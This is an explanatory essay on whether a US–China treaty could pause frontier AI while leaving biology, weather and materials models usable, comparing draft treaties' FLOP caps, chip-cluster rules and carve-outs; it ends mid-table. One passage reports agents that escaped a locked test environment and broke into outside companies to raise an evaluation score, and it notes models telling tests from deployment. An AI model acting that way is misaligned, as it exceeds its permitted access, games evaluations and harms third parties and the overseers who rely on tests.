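# Could a US–China treaty pause frontier AI and leave other deep learning intact?

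## What would be paused, and what would carry on?

A pause on frontier AI is a proposed agreement to temporarily stop building AI systems more capable than today's best. Most versions start with the United States and China, because companies in the two countries build the leading systems. Supporters fear that developers will soon build a system they cannot control. Many of them also want the rest of deep learning to carry on, because it helps doctors read scans, chemists search for materials and forecasters predict the weather. Both kinds of work use the same chips and data centers and many of the same methods, so negotiators would need to identify a feature of frontier work that these other uses lack.

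### How a model is built and run

Deep learning is a way of getting software to learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The software is a neural network, a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. In training, the network makes a guess, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough examples, the weights capture many of the patterns in the data.

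Developers train large general models in two stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, the network learns from billions or trillions of samples of text, pictures or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers adapt the model. They may train it on worked examples from one field (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts (reinforcement learning). Inference comes afterwards, whenever someone asks the finished model a question and the chips compute an answer using weights that no longer change.

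For most of the past decade, the gains came mainly from larger training runs. Since early 2025, according to the same review, more of them have come from post-training and from inference, where "reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before answering and use more computing on each question. Inspectors who monitored only the initial training run would miss much of what now improves models.

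The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb for language models puts the total at 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes. For each token, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition as the data pass forward through the network, and about four more operations when the algorithm works backward to correct errors. A model with a trillion weights, all in use, that processes 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need some 3,000 years. A hundred thousand would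 need about twelve days at full speed, but more like a month in practice because real runs are much slower.

The FLOP count measures how much computation went into training a model. Nobody can tell from it what the model learned, and a better method can produce the same ability with fewer FLOP.

Chatbots, protein models and weather models use the same kind of arithmetic and can run on the same chips. The numbers entering a layer stand for word fragments in a chatbot, amino acids and the positions of atoms in a protein model, and temperature, pressure and wind at points around the globe in a weather model. In each case the arithmetic is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which an accelerator chip does with thousands of small units that multiply and add in parallel. The chip's owner can move it from proteins to chatbots by loading different software. Jobs differ in how many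 chips they need, for how long, and how tightly engineers must wire the chips together.

### Narrow and general, AGI and ASI

Developers train a narrow model for a single domain, such as protein structure or weather, and it cannot do general tasks. A general-purpose model can write code, summarize a contract and plan a trip. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors.

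That line is clear in many cases. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to many other tasks, including designing new peptides. A treaty that used this classification would cover tools it was meant to spare. The line is also unclear when a developer makes a medical product by training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images, because the product still contains a general model.

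Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Politicians do not always distinguish between them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which includes AGI. Read broadly, the definition might also cover products already on sale, because leading models match or beat experts on standard tests in many subjects. The wording could determine whether a ban starts to restrict systems on the day it comes into force or only years from now.

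### Four meanings of "pause"

Any version of the proposal has to meet two requirements. It must stop frontier development, so that neither country ends up with a more capable general system than it had at the start. It must also leave other deep learning usable, so that a hospital or a materials laboratory can still train its models, run them and get chips for them, without delays that make permission to do so worthless. Banning all large computers would meet only the first requirement, and doing nothing would meet only the second. People use "pause" to mean at least four different things, which differ considerably in how well they meet both requirements.

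One option is a cap on the size of training runs. In 2023 the signers of an open letter asked laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a passage that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes in a draft bill on data centers. A treaty would replace that comparison with a number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A cap alone would still allow every smaller run, in any field, and all inference on existing models. It is simple to state because it applies whatever the model is for. But developers could still seek better methods below the limit, use more compute for inference and, unless the treaty limits post-training separately,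 keep improving old models.

A halt to all capability research is meant to close those gaps. MIRI pairs its cap with restrictions on research because better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs. Its draft is narrower than a full halt. It would control or forbid work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that significantly advance general-purpose systems, but would expressly permit medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. A full halt would let people do little more than run existing models and apply known methods to new data. A chemist who found a better way to train a network on molecules might also have found a better way to train a chatbot, without necessarily knowing it. A full halt therefore does best on the first test and worst on the second. It would also require inspectors to keep track of ideas,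 and MIRI concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

An agreed slowdown is much milder. Its best-known advocate, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would spend longer on safety work between models, and outside evaluators would check that they had. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that in November he added a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to build the next one, except for safety work. The rules would bind only frontier companies, so they would hardly affect a laboratory that trains protein models. A slowdown does less well on the first test, because it is designed to let the frontier keep moving. Common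 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quoted Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

The last is a conditional pause, in which all work, including frontier training, continues until a test finds something dangerous. The pause then applies to the models that failed, and narrow work should be untouched. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the GPT-4 period for companies to stop together after such a finding, cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Amodei's November plan also includes a conditional pause, which he prefers to limits on computing. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators would block the training or release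 of a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. According to Diario TI, he proposes no values for the thresholds.

Everything then depends on the tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, think case-by-case approval could become "safety-washing", with dangerous work going ahead with official backing.

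### Who asks for a pause

The most sweeping public appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and the institute soon counted almost 65,000 names. The institute argues partly that people can have the benefits of AI without superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, contrasts superintelligence with "controllable AI tools" for particular problems in health, energy and education.

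The statement's signers do not entirely agree on what it calls for. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement also does not specify at what point development becomes forbidden. Since nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, a government enforcing the prohibition would have to use something like a cap or a limit on research.

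The second appeal came from inside the industry in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The count later passed 1,300. The signers worried that AI systems that help build their successors could speed up development until people no longer understood or controlled the results. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation (Axios 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Their letter asked Washington to back an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international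 coordination to pace automated research*). OpenAI endorsed the signers, saying that frontier development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

In his September essay, Amodei raises the same two worries, self-accelerating research and the escaped agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He writes that he dismissed the idea of a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, so the extra time would have helped little. He now thinks a year or two would help a great deal.

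None of these three appeals is for a treaty that halts frontier training. The first concerns superintelligence, the second the means of slowing down, and the third a slower pace. A smaller group wants an actual halt, including MIRI and, in domestic law, Sanders and Casar, whose bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

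### Why others oppose one

Amodei (2026) also opposes a full stop, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

Governments keep repeating the worry about rivals. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei had added to this suspicion by tying his slowdown to tighter restrictions on chips for China, as The Indian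 Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against a treaty, because a treaty that worked would stop both sides. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much stronger limits, replies in roughly this way in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says the objection appears to concern an American pause that China ignores, and that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The remaining doubt is whether inspections could catch cheating.

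The claim that developers can build powerful AI safely is harder to assess. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it, and Amodei's account of the summer's incidents does not make the claim more reassuring. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, take a middle position. They want the government to prepare now for a possible slowdown, with measures that would have few downsides if the danger proves overblown, and they think good preparation might even let capabilities advance faster than they do today.

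Fist and Khan also cite the loss of benefits such as new cures and abundant robotic labor as a reason not to slow down lightly. An exemption for medicine and science is meant to address this loss, but how well it would do so depends on which kind of AI would produce the benefits. Amodei, who began as a biologist, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If that requires general systems able to do the work of whole research teams, exempting protein models would preserve only a fraction of the benefit. Medicine would lose much less from a pause than he fears if tools like AlphaFold can do most of the necessary research.

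## How do draft treaties separate banned from permitted AI?

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), first classifies models by how much computing they take. Officials consider a model's purpose, such as medicine or weather forecasting, only later, when they decide on exemptions. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, researchers at MIRI, wrote the draft's fifteen articles, with notes on each. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

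Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China. It would appoint a Director-General to lead the Coalition Technical Body, which would handle declarations, permits and technical rules.

### The limits on training and on chips

The draft caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval, and smaller runs need none. These limits apply to protein models and chatbots alike, because the draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters. Its definition of AI is just as broad, and Scher and colleagues concede that it may be too broad. They say it should not cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

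The ceiling for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many of them had published the weights, which cannot now be recalled. The authors think governments cannot stop people from running these models but can stop them from improving the models substantially. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Oddly, a laboratory could get approval to train a new protein model from scratch with 5 × 10^23 FLOP but could not use the same amount to improve the model it already had. The draft also leaves open whether several smaller runs on one model would count toward the ceiling together.

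The developer of a run that needs approval must submit all its training code, give officials supervised access to its training data and estimate the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. Once training starts, officials can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. This procedure applies in every member country, so a German drug company would also need both signatures.

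The inspectors' one definite check is whether the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. But the list would also hold back new methods from harmless fields. A chemist who invented a better network for molecules could try it below 10^22 FLOP, but couldn't use it in a larger run until the Technical Body added it to the list, which either country could block.

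A separate hardware rule applies to what Scher and colleagues call a covered chip cluster, which is any group of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Each cluster must sit in a facility that its government has declared to the Technical Body, where inspectors can monitor it. Chips count together if they share a site, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work jointly on one task.

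Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A research hospital could exceed the limit with three standard eight-chip servers in one building. Large data centers could stay in place and remain privately owned, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The paper describes this as a modest burden because cloud customers already work this way.

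Since the two rules operate separately, a hospital that trained a small model on its 24 chips would not need permission for the run, but inspectors would still monitor the chips. The draft presumes that any developer whose run exceeds a limit without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's actual intentions. A weather service that trained a model above 10^24 FLOP without an exemption would therefore have the same legal standing as a secret superintelligence project.

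### Why the limit is in FLOP

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they settled on limiting training compute, measured in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Limits applied only after training might come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive inspections. Developers can estimate FLOP in advance, and large training runs need expensive, specialized chips that governments can track.

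Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found several that would add criteria besides training compute. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data or quantify a model's architecture. The number of parameters is easy to state, but it tends to rise with training compute and is harder to monitor. PauseAI, a campaign group, would include models that developers expect to surpass GPT-4, though it admits that this may be hard to enforce. FLOP also has a weakness, because the link between compute and ability is only a pattern that researchers have observed so far.

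The proposals in the review start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. MIRI's cap is slightly below the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That Chinese model was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues did not expect models below the cap to be dangerous with the methods of the time, and they wanted some margin in case methods improved. They chose 10^22 FLOP for the lower threshold partly because models of that size had so far appeared harmless. They based both thresholds mainly on the danger of general models, with little regard to how much computing a useful scientific model needs.

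Even counting FLOP requires a rule, because chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits and calculate faster with fewer bits. If a treaty gave an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, developers could halve their official total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. The draft prevents this by counting either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

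### What sixteen chips can do

The 16-chip limit is meant partly to make a banned run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. An H100's rated speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 731 days, or about two years.

In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40% of their rated speed, every run takes two and a half times as long. Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days and two years, but they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the rated speed, and 50% utilization, which cancels that gain. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

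| Training on 16 H100s | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 10^24 FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, full rated speed | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 16-bit, 40% utilization | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 8-bit, 40% utilization | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |

Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore pass 10^22 FLOP in a few weeks at most, which the proposal accepts, but would need years to reach the main ban's limit. The post-training ban is less secure because sixteen chips at 40% utilization reach its limit in three to six months. A small group could take a published frontier model and train it past that limit without owning a covered cluster, if the model fits in the chips' memory.

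A much higher chip limit would defeat the purpose, because a thousand H100s at 40% utilization could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about a month. The authors think the limit might even have to come down to eight chips.

### Who grants the exemptions

Under Article IV, the Technical Body "may authorize" exemptions, called carve-outs, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations (tests of whether a model is dangerous, which can involve training it further) and any other activity that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

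No one is entitled to an exemption. A company with a harmless medical model could apply, but the Technical Body could refuse. If it agreed, either the United States or China could still veto the decision, and the draft specifies no grounds or deadline for a veto. China could block an exemption for an American carmaker because it competes with Chinese carmakers, or withhold it during a trade dispute, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese company. The Director-General could not easily oppose the two governments, which fill the post by consensus and can recall whoever holds it.

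The presumption of approval may also give developers less assurance than it appears to. It comes from the Technical Body, but a developer needs signatures from the American and Chinese inspectors for a run of this size. The draft does not specify whether the presumption binds them.

The list in Article IV omits materials science and weather forecasting, although the Director-General could add them. Article VIII's limits on research do not cover applications such as materials science and climate modeling, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This is the closest the draft comes to exempting a field by rule, since a scientist does not have to apply. But the training limits remain, so a materials scientist could freely design a new model and still need two signatures to train it above 10^22 FLOP. The Technical Body could also redraw the boundary of restricted research,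 subject to the same vetoes.

The draft protects small-scale work most firmly. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without approval, and clusters of up to 16 H100s may operate outside declared facilities. The Director-General could tighten either limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. People could also keep running existing models in declared facilities, but the owner would have to switch off the chips if inspectors could not tell what they were doing.

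A sister version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It distributes power differently, requiring a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for carve-outs. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, so ten votes could exempt a medical model over the objection of the United States or China. A developer seeking approval for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could treat 30 days without an answer as approval, unless the agency had asked for more time. This version is stricter on research, however, because it has no general exemption for work on specific applications.

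Scher and colleagues defend the two vetoes as a reflection of power. They think no agreement could work without both countries, and that each will insist on doing its own checks on the other. They may well be right, but scientists everywhere would then depend on relations between the two governments.

### A simple cap and a conditional treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older draft without carve-outs, also sets a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Moratorium Threshold. Above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Ignoring differences in number format, sixteen H100s at full speed would cross the lower threshold in less than 18 hours, so many university laboratories would have to comply.

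Miotti exempts no field. Countries may add their own rules for particular uses of AI, but these cannot override the cap, so a government could not exempt its hospitals. His ban covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as training them. Read literally, it would ban the 50 to 100 large models that existed by mid-2025, along with any medical product built on one of them. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would let existing users keep running the models they already have.

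Miotti's older draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of FLOP, so it covers such systems even when their training stays below a compute cap. But again, nobody can be sure before training whether a model will fall under the ban. The draft's counting rule is also weaker than MIRI's, because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no conversion for shorter number formats. Two countries could therefore report different totals for the same training run.

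The conditional AI safety treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose at the end of their review, would ban nothing at the start. Government AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold, for which the review gives no figure. For models above it, the institutes would run tests during training, with access to the models' inner workings, and auditors would examine each developer's security and management. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the governments would have to make sure that its development paused. An article in the South China Morning Post presented the idea as a deal for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to sign, with limits that would apply only when models came close to causing global threats.

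| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the ban | Training above 10^24 FLOP, or post-training above 10^23 | More than 10^24 FLOP, or human-level ability at any FLOP | A finding of unacceptable risk in a model above the compute threshold |
| What needs oversight | Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Systems from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | All models above the threshold |
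| What is exempt | Smaller runs, by rule; medicine, self-driving and safety evaluations, if officials agree | No named field; systems below 10^21 FLOP escape the required safeguards | No named field; models below the threshold escape the audits |
| Who decides | The Technical Body, with American and Chinese vetoes | A yearly conference of members, and later an international agency | Safety institutes judge the risk; governments enforce the pause |

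For most narrow models, the conditional treaty would be the least restrictive of the three. A weather model above the threshold would have to pass the audits, but the institutes would be unlikely to find an unacceptable risk in it, so its developer could probably continue without a carve-out.

Biology is less certain, because the institutes would also have to consider malicious use. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous outside the test. A model might answer hard questions about viruses, for instance, without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Pausing every model with a worrying result could stop useful medical research, but an institute that waited for proof of real danger might act too late. Scholefield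 and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model is acceptable, which suggests that doubtful models should be paused.

It is also not fully settled who decides. Governments may let only their own institutes examine their companies' models closely, so the authors expect that the institutes will have to accept one another's results. In practice, the American institute would judge American models, and China would have to trust its verdict. The authors give no rule for resolving disagreements. When they wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organizations together did similar work. The article in the South China Morning Post called for China to join the existing international network.

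The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would also hold an international laboratory to the same rules as everyone else, whereas several other proposals would let a single such laboratory build models larger than anyone else may build. The treaty's aims are fairly narrow, however. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, acknowledges that it does not cover mass unemployment or extreme inequality, so development of a model that threatened to cause only these could continue.

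### Would fixed exemptions be better?

There is good reason to give officials some discretion, because a list of exempt fields is easier to get around than a review of the code and data. If medicine were automatically exempt, a company could train a general model mostly on medical texts and call it medical technology. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for their wide definition of AI, saying that a treaty that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to seek superintelligence by some other method.

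But their draft gives officials far more freedom than they need to prevent false labels. Officials must check what a model is and what it can do, but they don't need a veto without reasons or an approval process without a deadline. Negotiators could write down the conditions for a carve-out, require inspectors to explain a refusal, and adopt the sister version's rule that silence counts as approval after 30 days. The United States and China could keep their vetoes under all of these changes. A hospital would know what it had to prove and when to expect an answer, though either government could still turn it down.

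## How much computing do biology, materials and weather models use?

MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP, but it would require approval for larger ones and ban those above 10^24 FLOP unless officials granted an exemption. Weather and materials models appear to stay far below the ban, though some weather models come close to needing approval. Most biology models are tiny, but at least three have passed 10^24 FLOP, and the largest took about two-thirds as much computing to train as the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.

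### Estimating the size of a run

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. It reads genomes one letter at a time and learns to predict the next letter, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word fragment. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained the larger version, which has 40.3 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters. Each letter is one token, so the rule of thumb for language models gives:

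6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion = 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers published the same figure. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that they used 2,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would take about 33 days to do that much computing.

The same calculation gives too low a figure for ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion weights. Brixi and colleagues list 771 billion training tokens, which would imply 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but they put the training run at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The figures differ because the 771 billion counts only distinct tokens, and the developers trained the model on many of them more than once. An official who knew only the size of the dataset would have placed ESM3 well below the ban's threshold.

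Computing can also be estimated from the number of chips and the days they ran, though usually less precisely. Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2, trained for two weeks on 64 chips and another two weeks on 128, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. If all of them were A100s, an older Nvidia chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, they could have performed about 7 × 10^22 operations at full speed. That is almost six times the 1.26 × 10^22 that Brixi and colleagues calculate from weights and tokens. Chips are idle for much of a training run, and the rule of thumb based on weights and tokens omits some of the work on long sequences, so the true figure is probably between the two. For weather models, chips and days are often the only information available, so the estimates below are rough.

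### Biology

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. The training compute that Epoch AI could find or estimate ranged from 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 could perform in under two minutes, to 10^24, about a hundredth of a frontier run. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. To reach 10^22 FLOP, a model with a billion weights would have to process 1.7 trillion tokens, more than twice the number of distinct tokens in ESM3's data. Most biologists who train models would therefore probably never have to ask for approval. But Epoch AI has compute figures for only a small part of its list and knows little about the models drug companies build for themselves.

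AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. On a standard test set of proteins with drug-like molecules bound to them, it placed about three-quarters of the molecules correctly. Its developers used 256 A100 chips for around 20 days, or roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. Asimov Press reports that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute as "AlphaFold", without specifying the version. If it meant AlphaFold 3, that would imply about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for AlphaFold 3. On either figure, the run would have needed approval but not an exemption.

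ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins together and can propose new proteins. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes a laboratory test in which a fluorescent protein designed with ESM3 still glowed, although it shared only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. The developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, confirms that the training took more than 10^24 FLOP, but by the more exact figure, stopping the run 7% earlier would have kept it legal.

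Evo 2 went well past the limit. It can help predict which changes to a gene cause disease. Brixi and colleagues trained a small classifier on its internal representations of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and tested it on variants left out of its training. Given one harmful variant and one harmless one, the classifier ranked the harmful one as more dangerous 95% of the time. Researchers also used Evo 2 to design whole genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. A laboratory can test a few hundred designs, so a 6% success rate is enough to produce complete working genomes.

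EDEN, another DNA model, is about the same size. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version, which has 28 billion weights. The team used it to design 33 peptides, short protein fragments, to kill bacteria, and 32 were active in the laboratory. The peptides are still far from medicines because the team has yet to optimize their toxicity, their stability and how the body handles them. The preprint comes largely from Basecamp Research, a company that collected the model's training data.

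Smaller recent models are also useful. The largest version of ESMC, a protein model that Biohub released in 2026, took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. That is less than a quarter of ESM3's total. Biohub built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of ESMC. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports that researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind tightly to five disease targets in cancer and immunology, and confirmed them in the laboratory. This suggests that protein design could continue at a high level under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, as long as inspectors approved the runs. It does not prove that the extra computing in ESM3 was wasted, because the two models have different purposes.

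The draft's lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would hardly restrict scientists who adapt existing models. About one in five models on Epoch AI's list adapts an earlier one. The phage designers, for example, trained Evo 2 further on thousands of phage genomes. One pass through 10,000 genomes of about 5,400 letters each takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP with the 40-billion-weight version, so they could make more than 7,000 passes before reaching the ceiling.

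### Weather

A weather model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state several hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. Developers train such models mainly on a record of past global weather, which is large for a scientific dataset but gains only one year of data annually.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, produces a set of possible weather forecasts for the next 15 days. It beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 measures. Training took five days on 32 of Google's TPU v5 chips. That is at most about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming the faster version of the chip running at full speed throughout.

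Microsoft first trained Aurora on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted it to tasks such as forecasting air pollution and ocean waves. In high-resolution weather forecasting, it did better than a leading physics-based model on 92% of measures. The initial training took about two and a half weeks on 32 A100s, which comes to 6 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. At full speed, they would have passed 10^22 FLOP, so Aurora is closer to needing approval than any other weather model considered here.

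ECMWF has run its own model, AIFS, as part of its daily forecasting since February 2025, and reports that it outperforms its physics-based forecasts by up to 20% on some measures. Training an early version took about a week on 64 A100s, or roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP. FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, is the smallest of the group. Its 15-day forecasts were about as accurate as the average of ECMWF's ensemble. Its initial training took about 30 hours on eight A100s, or about 10^20 FLOP, and later fine-tuning added to that.

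Training each of the four models took at most a hundredth of the computing at which the ban starts. Only FuXi is far below the level that requires approval. A weather service would need approval to train a model three times the size of Aurora on the same data.

### Materials

Materials scientists use two main kinds of model. Generative models propose new crystals. Interatomic potentials calculate the forces between atoms, so researchers can simulate a material's behavior without solving the full equations of quantum mechanics each time.

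Microsoft's MatterGen is of the first kind. Its developers used it to generate materials with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of them and measured 169. The model has about 47 million weights and was trained on some 600,000 crystal structures with at most 20 atoms in each repeating unit. Its training took a tiny amount of computing compared with any of the large biology models, even allowing for many passes through the data.

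Meta's UMA, an interatomic potential, is among the largest materials models. A single UMA model handles molecules, crystals and catalysts, and is at least as accurate as many models made for only one of them. Meta trained it on around 30 billion atoms. The medium version has 1.4 billion weights but uses only about 50 million of them for any one structure. At six operations per active weight per atom, one pass through the training data takes about 10^19 FLOP. This estimate leaves out the exchange of information between neighboring atoms, the extra work of calculating forces and any repeated passes. Even if these multiplied the total by 100, it would be only 10^21 FLOP.

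The table gives computing figures for biology, materials and weather models. Figures calculated from the number of chips and days assume that the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. The two figures for materials could be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Model | Subject | Training FLOP | Basis of the figure | Under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40 billion weights) | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Weights and tokens | Banned without an exemption |
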